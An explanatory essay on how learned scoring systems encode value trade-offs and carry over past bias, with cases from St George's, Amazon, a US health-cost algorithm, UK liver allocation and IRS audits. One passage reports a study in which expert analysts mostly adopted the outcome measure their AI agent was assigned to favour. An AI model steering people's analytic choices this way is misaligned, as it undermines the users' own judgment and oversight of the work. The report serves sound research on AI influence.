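# How scoring systems learn value trade-offs from historical data, and how past bias carries over

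## What a learned score is and how its weights express trade-offs

A scoring system turns an organisation's records about a person into a number, the score, which the organisation uses to rank people or make decisions about them. Lenders score loan applicants, hospitals score patients, and housing agencies score homeless people to decide who gets help first. More than 60 per cent of the US population lived in places where courts used such scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

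A committee can write the formula for a score by hand, but many organisations now use a computer to find the formula that best predicts an outcome in past records, such as who repaid a loan. That formula also determines how much of one good quality makes up for a lack of another, often without anyone having chosen that trade-off.

### The parts of a score

Take an invented college that marks applicants from 0 to 10 on school grades and from 0 to 10 on an interview, and then computes

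score = 2 × grades + 1 × interview

Grades and interview are the features, meaning the recorded facts that go into the score, and their weights are 2 and 1. A weight is how much the score changes when its feature goes up by a point and the others stay fixed. An applicant with 8 for grades and 5 for the interview scores 21, and so does an applicant with 7 and 7. The college treats the two as equals, so one grade point offsets two interview points. This ratio of the weights is an exchange rate, and it applies whether or not anyone on the admissions committee would accept it.

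The size of a weight means little on its own because it depends on the feature's units. If the college marked interviews out of 100 instead of 10, the interview weight would drop from 1 to 0.1, and a grade point would be worth twenty of the new interview points, which equal two of the old ones. More complicated models have no single weight per feature, and the trade-off between features varies from one applicant to the next. One can still ask how many extra interview points would make up for a lost grade point for a given applicant.

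To learn the weights from records, the college needs a label (much of the literature says "target variable"), which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. Suppose it picks the first-year marks of past students. It also needs a loss function, a formula that measures the error in each prediction, such as the square of the gap between predicted and actual marks. Training is the search for the weights that make the total loss over all past students as small as possible. If an extra grade point was associated with twice as many extra first-year marks as an extra interview point, training gives grades twice the weight of interviews.

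The last part is the threshold, the score above which the college says yes. In the usual notation, X is the features, Y is the label, R(X) is the predicted chance of Y given X, and t is the threshold. The decision rule is to act when R(X) is above t.

### Forecasting and valuing

The 2 in front of grades could be a predictive weight, meaning that grades forecast first-year marks well, or a value weight, meaning that the college cares more about grades than about interviews. Nobody can tell which it is from the number alone.

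*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, contrasts two ways an admissions office can weight its criteria. In the traditional approach, people argue about which criteria matter and how much, and they can consider need, character or an unusual life. In the other, people argue, if at all, about which label to predict, and predictive accuracy then determines the weights.

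The two kinds of weight sometimes conflict. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, so a model trained on reoffending counts youth against them. The same textbook's *Introduction* observes that judges are reluctant to do this in sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable. A court that sentenced by the score would be using a forecast as a moral judgment, one that many of its own judges reject.

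Training mixes the two kinds because it uses only correlations between features and the label, and those have many sources. If the label is itself a past judgement, such as a manager's rating, then whatever influenced the manager will help predict the rating, and the manager's values end up in the weights looking like facts about employees. A feature's weight also reflects anything else the feature stands in for. Suppose the two-to-one formula describes first-year marks exactly, and applicants with one more grade point also score half a point higher at interview on average. If the college drops the interview and retrains, the weight on grades rises to 2.5, even though nobody values grades more than before.

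Past treatment also affects the data a score learns from. *Introduction* describes an early medical model that assigned a lower pneumonia risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but probably arose because hospitals had been admitting asthmatic patients and caring for them. That makes it a bad guide to whom a hospital should admit.

### Why organisations learn weights from records

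Setting the weights by hand is difficult because people are often unable to state the rules they follow. Expert systems, an earlier generation of software, tried to encode the reasoning that specialists gave for their decisions, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* lists this inability among the reasons they failed. Learned formulas apply in the same way to every case, and in many direct comparisons they predict better than experienced people. *Introduction* cites a 2002 study in which automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting.

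The purpose of a handmade rule can also be unclear. The legitimacy chapter describes work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with severe rent burdens and rarely explained why. To learn a rule from data, the authorities would at least have had to name what they were trying to predict.

Learning weights from existing records also avoids the cost of collecting new data. But those records were made for other purposes. Hospitals keep billing data in order to bill, and Liu and colleagues point out that most institutional data comes from administration. The case for learned weights is therefore strong where the recorded label is the actual goal, and it weakens quickly the more the label differs from the goal.

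### Where values enter

The choice of label is the largest of these decisions. People roughly agree on what counts as spam, but not on what makes a "good employee". A model trained to predict sales figures will learn different weights from one trained to predict length of service, even if both use the same personnel files. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) identifies how an organisation defines its label as one way discrimination enters a system.

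For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose a label. The interviewees wanted a label that was valid, meaning that it captured what they cared about, but also simple, predictable from the data, portable to other sites and cheap to obtain. When a label failed one of these criteria, they sometimes replaced it. Data scientists may therefore reject a label that captures the right goal because it is hard to predict.

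Language models now also influence this choice. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting how people would fare without an intervention, using records in which some people had received it. Under suitable conditions, a simple solution is to train only on the people who did not receive it. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six older models used this or a similar approach for child welfare or health care. The five newer ones succeeded in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of health-care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate reached 99 to 100 per cent. Analysts may not catch the failures. In an Anthropic study that the paper cites, 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent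 had been randomly assigned to favour.

Somebody also has to decide which features the model may use. Gender can still affect the score when it is left out, because other features carry much of the same information. *Introduction* gives the example of a programming job, where the age at which a candidate started to program is relevant to the work but also correlates with gender. Excluding that feature loses relevant information, but including it lets some of the gender difference back into the score, and the data can't show which is worse.

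### Error costs and the threshold

A score used for yes-or-no decisions produces two kinds of error, and the threshold sets the rate at which one trades for the other. Suppose a lender loses 4 when a borrower defaults and forgoes a profit of 1 when it refuses somebody who would have repaid. Write p for an applicant's chance of repaying. On average,

- lending costs 4 × (1 − p)
- refusing costs 1 × p

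Lending costs no more than refusing when 4 × (1 − p) ≤ p, which rearranges to p ≥ 4/5, so the lender should lend when the chance of repayment is at least 0.8. In general, the threshold is the cost of a default divided by the sum of the two costs. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so losses of 400 and 100 also give 0.8, because four good loans still offset one default.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace this derivation to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked it out for medical treatment in 1975. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, brought it into machine learning and warned that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A lender who counts the lost profit of 1 as a cost of refusing and again as a gain from lending lowers the threshold in the example from 0.8 to 0.67. Even professional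 documentation can contain an error in this arithmetic. The scikit-learn software library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, uses credit data with costs of 5 and 1 and gives the cut-off for calling an applicant a bad risk as 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6.

The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 80 per cent of applicants given a 0.8 chance of repaying do repay. It also doesn't specify whose costs to count, and the example counts only the lender's. If refusing a good applicant costs the applicant 3 as well as costing the lender 1, and both losses count equally, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Economists use the term welfare weight for how much a benefit to one person counts compared with an equal benefit to another. The 0.8 threshold gives the applicant's loss a welfare weight of zero.

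Few thresholds in use come from this kind of calculation. Dominitz and Manski describe 0.5 as a convention that makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. They also discuss an American guideline that recommends some form of preventive treatment to women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 0.017. They found no rationale for that figure in the guideline's documentation. By the formula, it implies that failing to treat a woman who will get cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. That ratio may be reasonable, but readers have to work it out from the threshold. In other cases, capacity sets the threshold. A college with 200 places admits the 200 applicants with the highest scores, so the relative weight its threshold implies for the two errors changes each year with the number of applicants.

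Assumptions about how bad each error is can also enter earlier, through the measure that developers use to train or select a model. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, treats both errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* that in prostate screening one error can end in death and the other in needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness. The standard loss functions also make assumptions about the two errors. Squared error amounts to averaging evenly over all possible relative weights of the errors, while log loss puts extra emphasis on cases where one error is far worse than the other.

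A developer can build the costs into training or leave them for the threshold. Elkan recommends training on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as a choice between a tool tied to a single objective and a general one that can serve changing purposes. Dominitz and Manski prove that, given unlimited data, separating training from the choice of threshold loses nothing if the prediction model is correct. If the model is wrong, as most are to some degree, choosing model and threshold together sometimes does better. The trade-off is much easier to inspect in the threshold, though, where it is one number, than in a model whose training spread the costs through all the weights.

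### Three things called past bias

When people say a score inherits past bias, they may mean any of three things. Bail illustrates the difference well, because a court could train a score on any of three labels.

A model could be trained on judges' earlier decisions to detain or release. If those judges were harsher on one group, the model learns that harshness too. Such prejudice in the decisions themselves also affects performance reviews, essay marks and admissions records, like those that St George's medical school in London used to automate its selection.

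The court could instead use rearrest, which doesn't depend on what any judge thought. But the court wants to know about crime, and arrests are a distorted measure of it. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and officers may stop and arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct. Health spending is likewise a distorted measure of illness.

The third candidate is failure to appear in court, which the court can record without error. Some defendants miss their date because they are evading prosecution, and others because their employer won't give them the morning off. A model trained on these records can accurately predict everyone's chances of missing court and still rank people in insecure jobs as worse risks. Fairer judges or cleaner data wouldn't change that. The court would have to make it easier for people to attend, perhaps by holding evening sessions, or decide that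 some reasons for absence shouldn't count.

All three problems can affect a single label at once. *Introduction* describes a hypothetical hiring model trained on performance ratings that tend to be lower for one group of employees. The managers may be prejudiced, the workplace may be hostile to that group, or its members may have gone to worse schools. A firm can't tell from the ratings alone how much each cause contributes, so it needs evidence from outside the records that trained the score.

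## Copying past decisions

An organisation with no record of how things turned out can still learn a score, because it usually has a record of what it decided. It takes the files its staff read, uses their decisions as the label, and finds the weights that best reproduce those decisions. From then on the formula does the deciding. Psychologists call the first step policy capturing, and the use of the formula in the expert's place judgmental bootstrapping. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, writes the formula as an ordinary regression:

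Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

The X's are the facts in the file and the b's are the weights. Y′ is the expert's forecast, not anything that later happened.

Copying past decisions with a formula saves a lot of labour. Armstrong describes twelve physicians who chose hospital interns from 200 applicants. Each physician spent about eight minutes on each folder, and then they all met for two full days, for a total of about 64 physician-days. A clerk could enter the same data into a formula in less than a day.

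### The corn judges

The earliest example in this literature is a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, on how experts judge corn. He drew on a 1917 study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. According to Armstrong, the experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to a typical expert's ratings reproduced them closely. But the formula correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Its weights showed that the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear.

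Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that an ear's length, weight and number of kernel rows were of no use for picking high-yielding seed. The judges shared a stable standard that a formula could easily learn, but that standard had little to do with yield. Agreement among experts shows that there is a policy to copy, but not that the policy is good.

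### Why the copy often beats the expert

Half a century later, psychologists found that a formula copying a person's judgments could be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used eleven scores from a standard personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients, whom hospitals had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the clinicians' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

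The formula did better than the clinician it was modelled on for 25 of the 29 clinicians, or 86 per cent (later reviews by Robyn Dawes give 26). The margin was small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The result mostly held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

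His explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they don't apply their own policy in the same way every time. The formula does. An equation he adapted from earlier work shows how much this matters:

- accuracy of the formula = G × E
- accuracy of the clinician = G × E × S + extra insight

G is how closely the clinician's formula matches the best possible linear formula, E is how well that best formula predicts the diagnosis, and S is how closely the clinician sticks to their own formula. The averages were 0.68, 0.46 and 0.77. The accuracy of the clinician's formula is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The clinician's own accuracy is lowered from that by about 0.07 because of inconsistency, and raised by about 0.05 because of insight that a linear formula can't express. Since the loss is slightly larger than the gain, the copy is slightly more accurate than the clinician.

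If inconsistency is the problem, averaging several people's ratings should also help, and it did. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings reached 0.35. Averaging had left little random error for a formula to remove, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

Dawes applied the method to admissions for the psychology doctorate at the University of Oregon. In his 1971 study, which Armstrong summarises, he fitted a formula to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants, and its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those decisions. The committee hadn't admitted anyone whom the formula placed in the bottom 55 per cent, so it could have rejected those applicants without reading their files and still admitted the same people.

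*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the best-known Oregon figures. Faculty members rated 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings. The formula that copied the committee reached 0.25. Dawes also fitted a formula directly to the later faculty ratings, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, and it reached 0.38.

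The committee's well-known correlation of 0.19 is also uncertain. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. With so few students, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The studies taken together are better evidence for the copy. Armstrong reviewed eleven comparisons and found the copy more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

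### Do the expert's weights matter?

Dawes at first thought that the formula distilled the expert's knowledge, but then wondered whether any sensible formula would do as well. He had a research assistant test this by building 10,000 formulas for each data set. The assistant fixed only the direction of each feature's weight, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and drew its size at random. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes quotes his earlier explanation and says he was wrong.

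These correlations with the true outcome in four of the data sets come from the 1979 article. Dawes put all features on a common scale before applying random or equal weights.

| What was predicted | Expert | Copy of expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
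| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights beat both every time. Equal weights also beat weights fitted to real outcomes in three of the four rows, because those samples were too small to estimate the weights reliably. Bank loan officers who predicted bankruptcies classified 74 per cent of firms correctly, and models that copied them classified 72 per cent correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 per cent correctly.

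So the experts contributed mainly by knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the score. The size of the weights mattered much less, because quite different weights produce similar rankings. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated features, X and Y, measured on the same scale. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although the exchange rate between X and Y is four times as high in one as in the other.

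That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but much less so for the applicants. Suppose the college from the previous section admits the top tenth of applicants, and that grades and interview marks are uncorrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the college switches from counting grades double to counting interviews double, about 44 per cent of its places go to different people. Because two formulas can be almost equally accurate and still select different applicants, accuracy is a poor guide to whether an exchange rate is right.

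Dawes's result also weakens the case for copying past decisions. If a college knows which features matter and in which direction, it can weight them equally without consulting the old decisions. Prejudice could still affect its choice of features, but the weights wouldn't carry over the old panel's prejudice.

### Consistent prejudice survives

Dawes's 1971 explanation, that a formula removes an expert's deviations from good principles, holds only if those deviations are unrelated to the facts in the file. A formula can therefore remove the effects of fatigue and headaches, but not prejudice against applicants with foreign names, because the name is in the file.

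Suppose assessors take 15 points off every applicant from one group, and their marks also vary at random from file to file with a standard deviation of 10. A member of the group who deserves to pass by 5 points falls 10 points short on average, but the random variation lets about 16 per cent of such applicants pass. A formula fitted to thousands of these marks reproduces the penalty without the random variation, so it rejects all of these applicants. It helps members who deserve to pass by 20 points, because they always pass under the formula, while the assessors reject about 31 per cent of them.

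Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning about this problem by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser: if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will reproduce it. Armstrong notes that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings should hope that reviewers are unreliable. In the one comparison where he found the model less accurate than the judges it copied, interviewers had rated Israeli conscripts on their chance of success, and researchers then checked the ratings against disciplinary records. The interviewers favoured recruits who were independent-minded, a quality with no obvious bearing on discipline, and Armstrong says the model consistently applied the wrong rule.

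Theorists have since proved more generally that a score trained on decisions treats a group worse the more biased the deciders were against it. We still can't tell from the fitted weights whether a committee was forecasting success or expressing a preference.

Policy capturing can at least reveal a bad weight, if someone checks the weights. In one study that Armstrong cites, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious the patient seemed, but suspiciousness was almost unrelated to actual assaults.

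### St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had 2,000 to 2,500 applicants a year for 150 places. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer, so the first screening decided most cases. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor himself, wanted to save staff this work and make the screening more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he began writing a program in the 1970s to mimic how he and his colleagues screened applicants.

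He seems to have fitted the program by hand. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that he analysed how staff made their choices and then adjusted the program until its choices matched theirs. In 1979 both the program and the panel scored the school's applicants, and their results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation. By 1982 the program was doing all of the first screening.

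The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average. Some staff later noticed these rules in an internal review. Franglen told them the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

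In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race discrimination law. They had recently published an article accusing other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that Franglen responded, "It used to be worse", and that Collier and Burke wrote to the commission the next day.

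In a report published on 25 February 1988, the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission didn't issue a formal notice against the school. The school tried to trace people who might have suffered and offered places to three of them.

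*A Blot on the Profession* points out that the program reproduced the panel's prejudice but added none. The school's test could not have detected this prejudice, because it measured only agreement with the panel. Suppose the panel had been turning away the same 60 people for the same reasons. A program without the penalties would have interviewed those 60 and left out 60 others. It would have been fairer, but it would have scored lower on the school's test because it disagreed with the panel on up to 6 per cent of files.

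St George's wasn't unusually prejudiced for its time. Twelve per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at the Westminster medical school. IEEE Spectrum argues that the commission caught St George's because the program put the penalties in writing, which a panel of assessors never does. Discrimination continued at other schools after the scandal. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. The Independent reported that twelve of the schools were significantly less likely to accept applicants with non-European surnames. A European surname predicted success better than ethnic origin did, and women were no longer at a disadvantage.

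### Amazon's recruiting tool

Franglen could have deleted his penalties, since he had written them as explicit rules, but Amazon's engineers had a harder job. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes a team that began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on ten years of résumés to recognise about 50,000 terms.

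Most of those résumés came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs weren't neutral between men and women. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but had no guarantee that they wouldn't mark down other terms associated with women. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

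Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

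The evidence that Amazon's software learned from sexist recruiters is weaker than the evidence at St George's, although people often cite it as an example. Dastin doesn't specify the label used to train the models. If they learned to predict whom Amazon had hired, they may have copied recruiters' prejudice. But if they learned what a typical past applicant looked like, the large majority of men among applicants would have been enough to produce the same pattern, even if the recruiters were fair.

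### Why deleting the group variable fails

Amazon's trouble with replacement terms follows from how regression works. Suppose a panel's marks were

mark = merit − 15 × G

where G is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A school wants to copy the panel without the prejudice, so it deletes G from the data. It keeps another feature, Z, which is 1 if the applicant was born in certain countries. Z has nothing to do with merit, and the panel never looked at it. But among applicants who are otherwise alike, those with Z = 1 are more likely to belong to the group by 0.6, say 70 per cent compared with 10 per cent. Membership can then be written as

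G = 0.1 + 0.6 × Z + r

where r is whatever Z fails to predict. Putting this into the first equation gives

mark = merit − 1.5 − 9 × Z − 15 × r

The 1.5 is the same for everyone, and r is unrelated to the remaining features, so the regression treats r as noise. It gives Z a weight of −9, which is the deleted penalty of 15 multiplied by 0.6. Statisticians call this the omitted-variable formula. In the college example, the weight on grades rose from 2 to 2.5 by the same formula when the interview was dropped.

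Deleting G changes who is penalised. Members with Z = 0 escape the penalty, while non-members with Z = 1 lose 9 points for resembling a group they don't belong to. If half of all applicants have Z = 1, then 87.5 per cent of members and 25 per cent of non-members do, and the average gap that the penalty causes between the groups falls from 15 points to about 5.6, so with a single imperfect proxy, deletion removes more than half of the gap.

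The benefit shrinks as the school adds features. In a linear model, the remaining gap is 15 points multiplied by the share of the variation in G that the other features explain. Z alone explains 37.5 per cent, which gives the 5.6 points. Surname, school, hobbies and choice of verbs might together explain 90 per cent, which would give 13.5 points. A model with 50,000 terms could identify most women without a column for sex.

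If the school keeps G in the regression instead, the formula puts the whole 15 points on G and nothing on Z, and anyone who reads the weights can see the penalty. Keeping G requires a record of who belongs to the group, which the British application form didn't provide. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form.

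## Predicting a recorded outcome that stands in for the real goal

St George's could have trained its program on students' exam results instead of the panel's decisions. A panel's dislike of foreign surnames doesn't directly lower anyone's exam marks, so the program would have had less prejudice to copy. In this second way of learning a score from records, the label is something that happened after the decision, such as a repaid loan, a hospital bill or an arrest.

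Somebody still has to choose the outcome, and the thing an organisation cares about is rarely in its files. Exam results aren't the same as being a good doctor. The school would be using a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the real goal. If goal, label and score are all in the same units, then for any one person

goal − score = (goal − label) + (label − score)

Training with more data and better software can greatly reduce the second bracket, but it does not change the first. If the label understates the goal more for one group than for another, even a perfect model of the label reproduces that difference in full.

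Suppose a health service wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict spending as a stand-in for illness. For each unit of illness, the service spends 1 unit of money on patients in group A but only 0.7 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. Even if the model predicts spending perfectly, a group B patient must be about 43 per cent sicker than a group A patient to get the same score. A group A patient with an illness level of 5 scores 5, while a group B patient needs a level of 5/0.7, or about 7.1, to score the same.

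The effect on who gets help can be much larger than 43 per cent. Suppose the two groups are equally sick, and the share of people at or above a given level of illness halves with each extra unit. If the service helps everyone who scores at least 5, about 3.1 per cent of group A qualify but only 0.7 per cent of group B. The effect is especially large in programmes for the sickest patients, because few people are that ill and a higher threshold excludes most of them.

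### Health spending and illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The score used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year.

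The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted spending well for both groups. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The score did not reflect these differences in health because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance does not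 explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include difficulties with transport, work and childcare, the way doctors treat Black patients, and distrust of the health system, but they do not establish how much each contributes.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure is better read as a measure of the disparity, though people often quote it as what a fair score would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, and it never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold.

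The tests of other labels better show what a usable score could do. The researchers trained three models that differed only in the label. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients, and how many of those patients were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
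|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As Obermeyer and colleagues say, all three models perform reasonably well on all three outcomes, but switching between them involves a trade-off. A health system that switched from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions would select patients who account for about a quarter less spending, which matters if it runs the programme to save money. But it would reach about 40 per cent more of the illness and nearly twice as many Black patients.

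Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected the score only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

### Survival after a liver transplant

Spending is a distorted measure of illness. The label behind the UK's liver allocation score has a different fault. It measures the right thing, but over too short a period.

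Since 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate most livers donated after brain-stem death. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival without a transplant, so survival beyond five years doesn't count.

In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.5 years without one and 15 with one. Over a lifetime, the transplant adds 37.5 years for the younger patient and 14.5 for the older one. With the five-year limit, it adds only 2.5 years for the younger patient and 4.5 for the older one, so the older patient comes first.

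Real patients show a similar pattern. In modelling based on 1,808 people assessed for transplants in Edinburgh, liver disease was about as severe, by standard measures, in patients aged 25 to 49 as in those aged 60 or over. The median benefit score was 706 days for the younger group and 1,317 for the older. When the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* appeared, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than the over-60s.

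In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out another effect of the limit. Most patients survive five years after a transplant, so their estimated survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years in nearly every case. Because this estimate hardly varies, it can't change the ranking much, whatever its weight in the formula. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. But the working group that recommended the scheme in 2014 had wanted a score that combined a patient's need with how much good the liver would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

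The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. A patient group objected in 2015 that the limit understated the gain to younger patients. A 2022 revision corrected a bias against cancer patients but kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that public attention to the list of features, which the health service had published and discussed, distracted from the label.

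The limit may not be the only cause. The model predicted a median survival without a transplant of 861 days for the younger Edinburgh patients and 263 days for the older ones, although the two groups' disease looked equally severe on standard measures. If those predictions are wrong, a longer horizon won't correct them.

Narayanan and colleagues do accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives less dramatic figures. Between 6 and 12 per cent of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. The scheme also replaced regional offering with a national list, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, and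 some of any improvement may come from that change.

A formal review has since recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, according to the *Response to the NLOS Review* by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by transplant benefit. A month later, work on the impact of the recommendations was under way, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

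### Overclaimed credits and unpaid tax

In American tax enforcement, changing the outcome a model predicts can reverse which group faces more audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited about 3.0 per cent of Black claimants and 1.0 per cent of other claimants.

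The main IRS program for selecting these claimants looks for people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to. The researchers compared that label with the total tax a person failed to report from any source. They used IRS audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which check nearly every line of a return, to simulate who would face an audit under each label. They also simulated an IRS that knew in advance what each audit would find.

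| Label | Black claimants, perfect knowledge | Others, perfect knowledge | Black claimants, predicted | Others, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| All underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The reversal also appears in the perfect-knowledge columns, so prediction error can't be the main explanation. Selecting returns by each of the two labels finds different mistakes. Under perfect knowledge, 80 per cent of the returns selected for overclaimed credits listed a child or other dependant whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. That mistake is more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules fit some family arrangements badly. For example, an unmarried person who helps support a partner's child often can't claim for that child.

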